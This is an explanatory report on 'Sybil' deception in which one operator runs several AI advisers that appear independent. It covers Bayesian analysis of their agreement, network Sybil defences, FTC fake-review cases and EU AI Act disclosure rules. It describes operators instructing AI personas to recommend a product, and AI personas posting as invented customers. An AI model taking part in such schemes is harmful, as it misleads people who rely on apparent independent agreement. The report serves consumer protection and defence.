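# One source posing as many AI advisers

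## What it means for one source to pose as many advisers

When several AI advisers give the same recommendation, people usually treat the agreement as evidence, and as stronger evidence the more advisers agree. That is reasonable only if the advisers reach their answers separately. Suppose a buyer asks five AI advisers whether a certain heat pump is a good purchase. Each has its own brand name and style: one is chatty, one uses tables, one keeps returning to the warranty. All five tell her to buy it. She doesn't know that one company runs all five and can set their answers.

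An adviser here is an AI system, or one persona of such a system, that gives a recommendation to a human who then decides. The developer is the organisation that trained the model behind the adviser. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the adviser and sets its instructions. One company can be both. Advisers are under common control when one party can decide what all of them output, whether or not it does. The company behind the five brands has common control even on days when it leaves the answers alone, and the buyer cannot tell which days those are.

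This kind of deception is much older than AI. A sockpuppet is a false identity that someone uses to support their own position while appearing independent. Walt Whitman, for example, wrote pseudonymous reviews of his own books. Astroturfing is an organised campaign that its sponsor disguises as the spontaneous opinion of many people. If the company earns a commission on the heat pump, its five brands are sockpuppets, and if it also fills a forum with posts from invented happy owners, that is astroturfing. The general term is Sybil attack, which the computer scientist John Douceur introduced in 2002. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by presenting many identities to a system that counts them, such as the buyer's tally of five to nil.

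### Operator, developer, model, evidence

Advisers can share any one of these four without sharing the others, except that advisers with the same model also have the same developer.

A shared operator is the most dangerous kind of common source, because the operator writes the instructions. It can rent models from five unrelated developers, so that nothing technical links the brands, and still instruct them all to recommend the heat pump. Running several advisers becomes deceptive when the operator passes them off as separate parties, so a bank that offers a mortgage adviser and a savings adviser under its own name deceives nobody. Counting operators can be hard in practice. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could establish only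 around 17,000 human principals (the people on whose authority the agents act) for its more than 1.5 million agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities. The ratio alone, about 88 agents to a person, doesn't prove deceit, since a person may run many agents openly.

AI advisers that share a developer usually do so innocently. Two operators may build on different models from the same company without ever communicating. But the company trained both models, so a slant it introduced in training, deliberately or by accident, could appear in both.

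Advisers are more closely linked when they use the same model. Reid and colleagues use the term "model monoculture" for several agents that share a base model, training heritage or prompt, and therefore share blind spots and errors. Five honest operators can give the buyer the same wrong answer this way.

Common evidence is the most ordinary case. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and a third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different and detailed arguments, but all of them rely on one credit-rating report. Bara calls the original observation or document from which one or more reports derive an evidence root. Both groups are unanimous, but the first has three roots and the second has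 one. If all five of the buyer's advisers read only the manufacturer's test sheet, they have one root between them. This can happen without anyone planning it, though a manufacturer could publish the sheet with such readers in mind.

Any of the four can turn an adviser into a copy, meaning an adviser that adds no information to what another has already said, however different its wording. In Bara's mathematical version of this condition, the new report carries zero further information about the fact in question, given the reports already in hand. Advisers that share something do not always meet this strict condition. Two advisers that read the same document may pick up different parts of it. A single operator could even run five advisers on five separate bodies of evidence without interfering with them. Their agreement would then be strong evidence if the buyer could know that the operator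 had not interfered.

### One party is not a conspiracy

Collusion takes at least two parties, and Reid and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as agents "from different principals" converging on coordinated behaviour that the rules prohibit. In a Sybil attack, a single party presents itself as many independent counterparties. Competition law makes a similar distinction. In a 1984 case about the Copperweld Corporation and its subsidiary Regal Tube, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers conspiracies only "between separate entities". It also held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single enterprise, and by that reasoning a company cannot conspire with its own brands.

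Detecting one operator behind several brands is different from detecting a cartel. Members of a cartel have to find one another and agree on terms, and any of them can later cheat or confess. An operator with five brands doesn't need anyone else's cooperation, so there is no agreement to discover, only an ownership record or a set of instructions that it keeps to itself.

In one borderline case, which Reid and colleagues also count as a Sybil attack, an attacker compromises other people's agents and makes them act on its behalf. These agents have different operators, but they are still under common control because one party can decide their output. The operators may be as unaware of this as the buyer is.

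### The worth of five yeses

Suppose that before asking anyone the buyer thinks the heat pump equally likely to be a good purchase or a bad one. Suppose also that an honest adviser is right 70% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the heat pump is good as

G / (G + B)

where G is the probability of getting exactly these answers if it is good, and B the probability of getting them if it is bad. The even prior odds cancel out. In the table, p is the accuracy of 0.7 and s is the buyer's suspicion, a 10% chance that the panel is not what it seems.

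| Situation | G | B | Probability that the heat pump is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser says yes | p = 0.7 | 1 − p = 0.3 | 0.700 |
| Five independent advisers say yes | p⁵ = 0.168 | (1 − p)⁵ = 0.0024 | 0.986 |
| Five copies of one honest adviser say yes | p = 0.7 | 1 − p = 0.3 | 0.700 |
| Five say yes; 10% chance that they are copies of one honest adviser | (1 − s)p⁵ + sp = 0.221 | (1 − s)(1 − p)⁵ + s(1 − p) = 0.032 | 0.873 |
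| Five say yes; 10% chance that one operator makes them all say yes whatever the truth | (1 − s)p⁵ + s = 0.251 | (1 − s)(1 − p)⁵ + s = 0.102 | 0.711 |

Five independent advisers would all recommend a bad heat pump only about once in 400 times, so their agreement is persuasive. If the other four are copies of the first, they will always repeat its recommendation, so their agreement doesn't change the probability that it is right. The difference appears with only two advisers. When two reports of 70% accuracy agree, Bara computes a 0.845 probability that they are right if they are independent, and 0.700 if one is a copy of the other.

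The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the general argument about human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement supports the guru's belief only if the follower is more likely to share that belief when it is true than when it is false. A blind follower shares it either way, so the two probabilities are equal and cancel in the likelihood ratio, and the agreement adds no support. The same is true of someone who goes along with the guru 80% of the time, or 40%, if the percentage is the same for the guru's true beliefs and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

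*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that the principle behind this, that opinions which are not independent add no weight, does not hold in general, and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some merit, because if a follower compared several gurus and picked the one with the best record, that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. The agreement among the five brands provides no such evidence, because none of them chose whom to follow and they agree because of a company's instructions.

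The bottom row of the table is surprising because a 10% suspicion of common control removes nearly all the confidence that the extra four advisers had added. This happens because a unanimous yes makes common control more likely. Averaged over good and bad heat pumps, five independent advisers all say yes about 8.5% of the time, while a panel whose operator wants a sale says yes every time. So after five yeses the buyer should raise her probability of common control from 10% to about 57%. If there is common control, the answers are uninformative and her probability that the heat pump is good returns to 0.5. Weighing the two possibilities gives 0.434 × 0.986 + 0.566 × 0.5, or 0.711.

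Honest copying does less harm, partly because a copied yes still contains one real opinion. Copies of an honest adviser also say yes only half the time on average, so unanimity raises a 10% suspicion of copying to just 39%. The effective number of advisers measures the loss of information. It is the number of independent advisers whose agreement would carry as much information as the panel's. A 10% suspicion of honest copying reduces the buyer's five advisers to about 2.3, and a 10% suspicion of an operator who dictates the answer reduces them to barely more than one. Even a 1% suspicion of that operator lowers her probability from 0.986 to 0.934, which is roughly what three independent advisers would give her.

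She can't fix this by asking more advisers either. If the 10% suspicion covers the whole panel, whatever its size, three yeses give 0.767, five give 0.711 and ten give 0.556. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that confidence rises and then falls in the same way in a problem with nearly the same numbers. In their example, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy has a 30% error rate, but 1% of pots come from workshops whose clay gives a positive result 90% of the time regardless of origin. If every test is positive, confidence in a British origin peaks after five tests and then falls back towards 50%. They ran a similar calculation for police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If 1% of line-ups steer witnesses towards the suspect and the odds of guilt start even, the probability of guilt never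 reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree.

A dissenting adviser can therefore be useful to the buyer. Four yeses and one no give the buyer 0.927, well above the 0.711 for five yeses, because an operator who makes every adviser say yes cannot have produced that result. Gunn and colleagues cite a similar rule in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases in ancient Judea, freed a defendant whom the judges unanimously found guilty. People seem inclined to trust unanimity instead. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of AI panels, found that high consensus fostered overreliance and that a single dissent eased the pressure to conform. But an operator who knows that one dissent makes the buyer more confident will have one of its five brands say no.

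The 10% is illustrative, and the true figure could be far lower or higher. The table also assumes that common control is equally likely whether the heat pump is good or bad. If sellers of bad heat pumps are three times as likely to set up such a panel (15% against 5%), five yeses leave the buyer with a 0.58 probability that the heat pump is good, which is lower than after a yes from one adviser she could trust.

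### What the buyer can see

The buyer sees names, styles and arguments, and may also see ratings and perhaps some past recommendations. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Each is worth something when the experts are human, but an operator with several brands can manufacture much of this evidence. It can instruct each adviser to argue from a different angle and have the advisers recommend one another. Goldman also warned that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. The warning applies to language models as well, since they write smoothly whether or not they are right.

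Knowing the interests behind the advice would help the buyer more, if she could find them out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows the sponsor can allow for that. The buyer doesn't know who is behind her five brands, or even that the same company is behind them all.

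The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts' opinions as independent until they have a reason not to, which would let them count how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed because people who work in one field very commonly take their views from some third person or group, and a layperson can know this. He accepted a presumption of partial independence for scientists, because outsiders have reason to expect them to criticise one another's views. For AI advisers, Goldman's position is more convincing than Pollock's, since a new brand may need little more than a new name and a new set of instructions, and there is no habit of mutual criticism to support a presumption of even partial independence.

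To count the five yeses as five separate opinions, the buyer would need some reason to think that each adviser could have said no when the others said yes. Whether an adviser could have done so depends on who operates it, which model it runs on and what it read. The buyer cannot tell this from the answers alone, as Bara proves for any rule that uses only the reports. She could ask each adviser who runs it, but the operator controls that answer too.

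## The Sybil attack in computer networks

Around the year 2000, programmers were building peer-to-peer systems, in which users' own computers store files and do work for one another. Any of those computers might be faulty or hostile, so the systems relied on redundancy. A user backing up her photographs would put copies on several strangers' machines so that one bad machine could do little harm. Other systems split private data into pieces so that no single machine held enough to reveal it. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, pointed out that both precautions work only if the user can tell whether two apparently different machines belong to different parties. If one party poses as all the machines she chooses, it holds every copy of her photographs or every piece of her data.

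Some systems also count names in votes. Protocols for Byzantine fault tolerance keep a group of computers in agreement even when some of them lie. According to *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006), virtually all of these protocols assume that at least two-thirds of the machines are honest, so a party with more than a third of the names can break them. Older networks hardly faced this danger. Yu's 2011 survey, *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, gives the example of an airline reservation system, where an administrator adds each machine, so the number of machines is reliable. The internet made it possible to build systems that anyone could join.

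Douceur credits Brian Zill with the name "Sybil attack", which comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a patient with sixteen personalities. It later emerged that the patient had once admitted inventing them. An earlier term for the same attack, "pseudospoofing", came from the Cypherpunks mailing list but never caught on.

### Douceur's model

The paper describes a simple network. Each real party, called an entity, has a pipe into a communication cloud. Any message sent into the cloud reaches every other entity within a bounded time, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender except what the message contains. An identity is a label that persists across messages, such as a code derived from a cryptographic key. Nobody else can forge such a label, but its owner can easily make a second one. Most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with persistence and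 forgery, but not with one entity making several identities.

Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty entities can do anything their resources allow, including presenting many identities. Douceur considers the problem from the perspective of one correct entity that has to decide which identities to accept.

Real networks lose messages, and attackers can flood them. Douceur deliberately left these problems out of his model network, because an attack that works in a network without them will also work in one that has them. He also left out direct cables between machines, since a cable would itself show that a separate machine is at the other end.

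### Tests and vouchers

Without a trusted agency, the entity can either test newcomers itself or rely on identities that it has already accepted. Testing, which Douceur calls direct validation, means setting a task that one party could not do alone under several names. He proposes tests of three resources:

- **Communication:** the entity broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a set interval.
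- **Storage:** it gives each identity a large amount of unique data that no program can compress, keeps a few excerpts, and uses them to check that all the identities are storing their data at once.
- **Computation:** it sends a random number y and asks for two more numbers, x and z, such that a hash function (a function with scrambled, unpredictable output) applied to x, y and z together gives a result whose last n binary digits are zeros. Only trial and error finds such numbers, and each extra zero doubles the work, but checking the answer takes one calculation.

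Any such test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine. A party with ρ times that machine's resources can therefore present ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down to a whole number), which is Douceur's first lemma. Suppose a network has 100 honest machines and one attacker with 51 times the computing power of the weakest one. The attacker can pass as 51 machines out of 151, or 33.8%, which is just enough to break a protocol that needs two-thirds of its members to be honest.

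The second lemma is that a single party can present any number of identities if the entity tests them one after another, because the party can reuse the same resources for each test. An attacker whose only computer solves the puzzle in a minute can collect 1,440 identities in a day. Storage tests are a partial exception, since the entity can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that fails. But the test data would leave little room on each machine's disk for useful work.

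In indirect validation, the entity accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. By the third lemma, a set F of faulty parties can then introduce unlimited false identities if |F| ≥ q, or if their combined resources at least equal those of q + |F| minimal machines. With q = 3, three dishonest parties with one accepted identity each can vouch for any number of false identities. Two parties are enough if together they have the resources of five minimal machines. If each has the resources of 2.5, each can get two identities accepted, which gives them four vouchers when they need only three.

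According to the fourth lemma, if honest entities do not coordinate the times of their tests, an attacker with one minimal machine can present ⌊|C|/q⌋ identities using only honest vouchers, where C is the set of honest entities and q is the number of vouchers each identity needs. With 100 honest entities and a requirement of ten vouchers, the attacker presents one identity to the first ten entities, another to the next ten an hour later, and so on until it has ten identities with ten honest vouchers each. A network that can survive bad behaviour by a third of its identities could then survive it by only a thirtieth of its members.

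To fix this, all the honest entities could run their tests at the same moment, but whether a newcomer can pass them all depends on the resource being tested. Douceur shows how to combine many computation puzzles into one and solve them together, which is why the solver of his puzzle must find a number for each side of y. Storage tests probably cannot run at the same time, because a machine cannot use the same bit of storage for more than one tester.

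### The need for an authority

Douceur concludes that a network without an authority would have to meet three conditions to prevent Sybil attacks. Its members would need nearly equal resources, they would all have to test all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required to accept an identity would have to exceed the number of faulty parties in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. The alternative is a logically central authority, a single source that everyone relies on to tell parties apart, even if it runs on many computers.

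Such an authority can be explicit, like a company that issues certificates, but some systems rely on one implicitly. CFS, a shared storage system, identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that oversees address allocation. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, though apparently unrelated to CFS, would remove much of the central allocation that CFS assumed.

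Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues accept that an authority could easily control Sybil attacks, but they see drawbacks. An authority that users worldwide will trust may be hard to find, its failure would stop the whole system, and many people may stay away if they have to pay or hand over sensitive information. A central server alone isn't enough. Yu observes that Amazon's recommendation system is centralised but still open to Sybil attacks, because stopping them requires tying accounts to real people. Simpler checks, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, deter only casual attackers. When Yu looked up the price of solving 1,000 CAPTCHAs, it was a few dollars.

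### Proof of work

Bitcoin avoids the problem by tying influence to computing power rather than to the number of identities. Its users have to agree on the order of payments so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. If they voted by internet address, anyone who could obtain many addresses would have many votes. In *Bitcoin* (2008), Nakamoto proposed a competition instead. Machines race to solve hash puzzles much like Douceur's, each solution adds a block of payments to a chain, and everyone accepts the chain that took the most work. Nakamoto calls this "one-CPU-one-vote", and a party gains no extra influence by using more names.

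The guarantee assumes that honest participants have more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. The larger the attacker's share of that power, the longer the recipient of a payment should wait before relying on it. With 10% of the power, an attacker has less than a 0.1% chance of reversing a payment once five blocks have followed it. With 30%, the chance after five blocks is still about 18%, and the recipient has to wait for 24 blocks to bring it under 0.1%. With 45%, the wait is 340 blocks, or more than two days at ten minutes a block. An attacker with at least half the power can always reverse the payment eventually.

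Proof of work doesn't overcome Douceur's first lemma, since a party with 51 times the computing power still has 51 times the influence. It does avoid the second, because influence lasts only as long as a party keeps computing, so nobody can build up votes by reusing one machine.

The method also depends on two features of money. Every participant can check for itself whether a payment is valid, so even an attacker who wins the race cannot create coins and can only take back its own recent payments. Nakamoto also expected an attacker with that much power to earn more by collecting new coins honestly than by cheating. By contrast, a person seeking advice usually can't check the answer, and an operator working on commission makes money by giving the wrong one.

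### Defences based on trust between people

SybilGuard relies on human trust being harder to obtain than a new identity. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues draw a graph in which each point is an identity and each link stands for real trust, such as between coworkers or relatives. An attacker can invent identities and link them to one another freely, but has to fool a real person to link one to an honest identity, and this kind of link is called an attack edge. Attack edges are the only connections between the invented identities and the honest ones, however many identities the attacker invents.

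To exploit this, SybilGuard sends walks through the graph, each following links from point to point for a fixed number of steps. An honest user accepts a stranger if the stranger's walk crosses her own. The method relies on social networks being fast mixing, which means that a fairly short walk could end almost anywhere in the network. If they are, two honest users' walks will probably cross. Walks from false identities can reach the honest part of the graph only over an attack edge. Walks that arrive at a point by the same link always leave it by the same link, so walks that cross the same attack edge follow the same path from there. SybilGuard therefore accepts at most as many false identities per attack edge as there are steps in a walk, or about 2,000 in a simulated network of a million honest users.

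Two years later, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the number of fake identities accepted per attack edge to about ten by using many short walks and comparing only their last links. For n honest users, the bound per attack edge fell from the order of √n log n to the order of log n. To outnumber a million honest users, an attacker would now need nearly 100,000 links of real trust, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. No defence that relies only on mixing can reduce the number of fake identities to zero, because an attacker who adds a few per link leaves the graph looking normal.

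Researchers disagree about whether real social networks mix fast enough. SybilLimit worked with walks of 10 to 15 steps on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and DBLP, a database of research papers. Other studies found slower mixing. Yu attributes much of the disagreement to whether experimenters first removed people with few links (fewer than five for SybilLimit). He defends the removal by arguing that a real system could require users to have five links.

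The assumption of few attack edges held up poorly in a field study. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined about 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. More than 70% had no link to another fake account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and over 9.8 million to ordinary users. If SybilLimit accepted ten fakes for each link to an ordinary user, it could admit nearly 100 million. These defences are also closely related to algorithms that look for communities in a network, which Alvisi, Clement and Panconesi (2013), in *Sok*, connect with the theory of random walks, but the fakes on Renren hardly formed a community that such algorithms could find.

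Yu's likely answer is that a Renren friendship isn't the kind of trust these defences require. He makes much the same point about Facebook in his survey, since people become friends there without knowing each other in real life. That is fair, but it means somebody has to build a network of strong trust before the defence can start. Their behaviour did expose the fakes on Renren. They sent friend requests at a high rate, strangers accepted only 26% of them (compared with 79% for normal users), and the friends they gained rarely knew one another. A detector based on these signs led Renren to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

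### From machines to advisers

The heat-pump buyer is in much the same position as Douceur's deciding entity, because she knows the five advisers only through their messages. AI agents increasingly face the same problem with one another. Reid and colleagues use "open environments" for settings where agents work over public infrastructure with no central governing authority. Creating extra identities there takes almost no resources. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together. The protocol gives each newcomer a minimum voting weight, w_min, so an attacker with m new identities gains influence of at most the order of m × w_min. But if a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of an established member's, 1,000 newcomers still have the weight of ten established members, and a program can create 1,000 agents. The paper concludes that agent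 populations need further measures such as rate limits.

Resource tests would not help the buyer, because they would only show her that someone had paid for computation, which any operator can do. The operator of the five brands already pays for five answers whenever a customer consults all five. By the first lemma, it can pass as five advisers if it has five times the resources of the smallest honest one, and it can rent those resources. A test demanding enough to stop it would exclude the small honest operators first.

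SybilLimit's bound is also far too loose for her. Accepting ten false identities per attack edge is a good result in a network of a million users, but her panel has only five members, so one such edge could be enough to fill it with false identities. An operator could also target her specifically. Yu discusses experiments by Bimal Viswanath and colleagues in which attack edges clustered around one honest user caused many errors in that user's judgements. He replies that the guarantee covers most users and that an attacker cannot surround everyone at once, but this does little to help the user whom the attacker has chosen. The operator also would not give itself away as the Renren accounts did, because its advisers only have to answer when someone asks.

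Vouching could fail her even if every voucher is honest. Suppose a consumer magazine, an app store and a bank each examine and approve a different one of the five brands. If nobody compares the owners, the company gets three sincere endorsements. The fourth lemma describes a similar failure, in which each group of vouchers tests only one of the attacker's identities.

Her best hope is therefore Douceur's authority, which would certify operators, unless she can use a voting rule that gives false names no advantage. The certificates would have to show both that each adviser is genuine and which advisers share an operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity scheme for agents, lists as one threat a "Sybil swarm" whose identities are all individually valid.

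Even an authority that verified identities perfectly would help the buyer less than it helps a network. In Douceur's model, a correct entity is one that follows the rules. Every correct machine returns the same photograph to the user who stored it, and she wants identical copies. An adviser can follow every rule and still be wrong about the heat pump, so extra advisers help the buyer only if they tend to make different mistakes. Five unrelated companies running the same model would pass any test of distinctness but could still make the same mistakes.

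## A seller's "independent" review sites, and the rules against them

Douceur's authority would tell a buyer in advance which advisers share a source, whereas consumer law mostly penalises sellers after they have posed as independent reviewers. In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought a case similar to the heat-pump buyer's, in which the product was a trampoline and the advisers were websites.

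### The trampoline case

Sonny and Bobby Le, brothers from Anaheim, California, sold trampolines under the brand names Infinity and Olympus Pro. Mondaq's *FTC Gives False Trampoline Advertising the Bounce* names three of their shopping sites: Infinity Trampolines, Happy Trampoline and Trampoline Jumpers. Visitors saw the logos of what looked like outside bodies, Trampoline Safety of America, the Bureau of Trampoline Review and Top Trampoline Review. *Endorsement Disclosures on the Front Burner Again at the FTC* (Edelman, 2017) reports that the first logo had a "Trampoline of the Year" banner. Clicking a logo opened that body's website, which had "expert reviews" and ratings for safety and performance. Each of these review sites recommended the brothers' trampolines. The Trampoline Safety of America site described the group as a third-party organisation of structural engineers, gymnastics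 coaches and other professionals.

According to the FTC, the brothers owned and ran all three. Bobby Le also posted reviews that seemed to come from ordinary owners, praising the "strong frames" of his own trampolines and disparaging other brands. MediaPost's *FTC Charges Trampoline Sellers With Creating Fake Review Sites* mentions a comment on a "Trampoline Mom" blog and a YouTube review. A shopper who compared three shops, read three expert bodies and looked up other parents' opinions could have heard from the same two people every time. The brothers also steered shoppers to those expert bodies by displaying their logos in the shops.

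The brothers agreed to settle. The proposed order barred them from repeating the false claims and required them to disclose any unexpected connection between an endorser and the company, clearly and close to the endorsement. They could still review products they sold, or competing products, if they told readers about that connection. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and invited public comments until 30 June 2017, after which they would decide whether to make it final. Each violation of a final order could carry a penalty of up to $40,654. The original conduct carried no such penalty because the FTC had brought the case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

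### The 2024 rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (16 CFR Part 465) took effect on 21 October 2024. Among other things, it bans fake customer reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and selling fake followers.

Section 465.6 covers what the Le brothers did. A business may not "materially misrepresent", expressly or by implication, that any "website, organization, or entity" it owns or controls is a source of independent opinions on a type of product the business sells. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to suspected violators, cites the trampoline case as an example and notes that the same conduct would now expose a seller to civil penalties.

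The first draft of § 465.6 was broader. The Chamber of Commerce objected that it could apply to retailers with house brands and to media companies whose review sites cover films from their own studios. A consumer group thought it would outlaw the customer review pages of Home Depot and Amazon. The FTC accepted these objections and limited the ban to material misrepresentations, excluding consumer reviews, which other parts of the Rule cover. But it refused to limit § 465.6 to sites whose "core service" is reviewing, because some sellers had created organizations just to award seals to their own products.

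Two commenters asked the FTC to guarantee that disclosing the relationship would keep a business within the law. The FTC replied that a disclosure cannot cure a false express claim of independence. If the site only implies independence, whether a disclosure is enough depends on the overall impression the site gives. The Rule also requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure to be visible on a website without clicking or hovering. A business that heads its site "independent heat pump advice" would be unlikely to comply by naming the site's owner behind a link at the foot of the page.

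The FTC explains that "independent" here refers only to claims that the reviews do not come from a business offering any of the products under review. Reviewers who meet this definition can still rely entirely on one another.

A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC must first prove that the business knew the practice was unfair or deceptive and prohibited by the Rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. A warning letter helps prove this, because a company that has received one can hardly claim it didn't know about the Rule.

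### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The first known enforcement step came on 22 December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name, according to Crowell's *Keeping it Real* (2025). But around the same time, the agency reopened and vacated, on its own initiative, a settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tools included one for generating customer reviews (DLA Piper, 2025).

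In April 2026 the FTC filed a complaint against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that they advertised as making children taller. The complaint relied on the Rule as well as Section 5 (Ferguson and Meador, *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2026). The alleged violations included rewards for five-star reviews, fake reviews by employees and invented social media profiles that praised the company on its own pages (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026). The FTC later finalised an order requiring the company and its two principals to pay $750,000.

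In the next case, in May, the Justice Department and the State of Illinois sued Premium Home Service over false identities on a much larger scale. The company allegedly created more than 15,000 fictitious profiles of local repair companies on Google Search and Google Maps, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*. It employed no technicians, according to the complaint as summarised in Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. The FTC adds that the company used invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. A householder who rang three local plumbers to compare prices could have reached the same company three times. Section 465.6 fits this scheme poorly because the fictitious plumbers offered repairs, not opinions about a market. The fake reviews fall under other parts of the Rule.

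Two cases in October 2026 had different legal grounds. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) explains that the FTC accused Digital Forensics of violating the Rule by creating and buying fake reviews. Some of the alleged reviewers were rideshare drivers the company paid to photograph its paperwork in different places, as if it had done work there. The FTC says GovAssist's website also cited fake reviews, but that complaint relies on Section 5 alone. It does not identify who made or bought the reviews, and the Rule's fake-review provisions apply only to those who wrote, created, bought or sold them.

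The Rule violations described in these lawsuits concern fake, bought or insider reviews. No court appears to have tested § 465.6 yet.

### Three cases with AI advisers

The answers below are an interpretation of how the Rule applies to AI advisers, based on its wording and the FTC's explanation. They are not rulings by the agency or a court.

Suppose first that a heat-pump seller runs five branded advisers, and all of them recommend its product. Section 465.6 plausibly covers this, because the seller is a business that controls the advisers, and their recommendations are opinions about a category that includes its own product. An adviser with its own website fits the wording easily, while one that exists only as a persona inside another company's app would have to count as an "entity". It is less clear whether the seller has misrepresented anything. It has if the advisers describe themselves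 as independent, but if they say nothing about ownership, the FTC would have to show that five brand names and five styles imply independence from the seller. This was easier to show for the trampoline sites, which claimed to be a third party. An AI persona that posts as a satisfied customer on a review site would break a different part of the Rule, § 465.2, which prohibits reviews by people who do not exist.

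A company that only earns a commission on the heat pump might escape § 465.6, even though it has much the same motive to dictate the answer, because the provision covers products that the business "sells" and such a company arguably sells only referrals. The FTC could still use Section 5 if the company deceived buyers about its interest, but, as in its case against the Le brothers, it would not have the Rule's penalties for a first offence.

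In the second case, a firm with no stake in heat pumps sells one model under five names. Its advice is independent in the FTC's sense because it doesn't come from a business that offers heat pumps, so Section 465.6 doesn't apply, even though a buyer who thinks she has five opinions has only one. There is an exception if she asks one of the five which AI adviser to consult for a second opinion. The firm does sell AI advisers, so if one of its brands recommends another while posing as a neutral judge of the market, the case looks much like the trampoline case. Section 5 might also apply if the firm says or implies that separate companies run the five brands, since that would plainly matter to a customer who paid for a second subscription to check the first.

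In the third case, five unrelated firms build advisers on the same model. None of them controls the others, and each can truthfully call itself independent of the heat-pump makers. Neither § 465.6 nor Section 5 seems to apply unless one of the firms makes a specific false claim, such as that it trained its own model. The five advisers may still make the same error, though nobody has deceived the buyer about it. All three cases concern trade, so they don't cover false comments to regulators, where a person posing as many promotes an opinion and may have nothing to sell.

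### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure from honest and dishonest advisers alike. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe four duties. Under Article 50(1), a provider must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, although systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The third duty covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and the fourth covers the labelling of deepfakes and certain published texts. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,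 whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) delayed their application until they were formally adopted in all languages. By early November, the Commission described them as adopted on its website and offered 23 language versions.

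A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. The duties apply to systems, not to the underlying models, as Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content* points out, so a firm that builds an adviser on another company's model must also comply. In all three cases above (the seller with five brands, the firm with one model under five names, and the five unrelated firms), every adviser could satisfy Article 50(1) by announcing that it is an AI.

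The duty to disclose that an adviser is an AI therefore does not, by itself, require anyone to disclose that several advisers are under common control or use the same model. The buyer learns that an AI is answering her, but not how many parties are behind the answers. This falls short of the duty's purpose, since the European Commission lists deception and "manipulation at scale" among the risks that Article 50 should reduce. EU consumer law may fill part of the gap, because it prohibits misleading commercial practices, and a seller posing as five neutral advisers could well be breaking that rule.

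The Commission does consider who is in charge when it assigns responsibility. It defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, which is close to what this report calls an operator. Employees who act on a company's instructions are not separate deployers, and the company remains the deployer even if it hires contractors to run the system. By that reasoning, a company that runs five advisers under different names is one deployer. A regulator that establishes this knows whom to hold responsible, but Article 50(1) doesn't require the company to tell the buyer that it runs all five.

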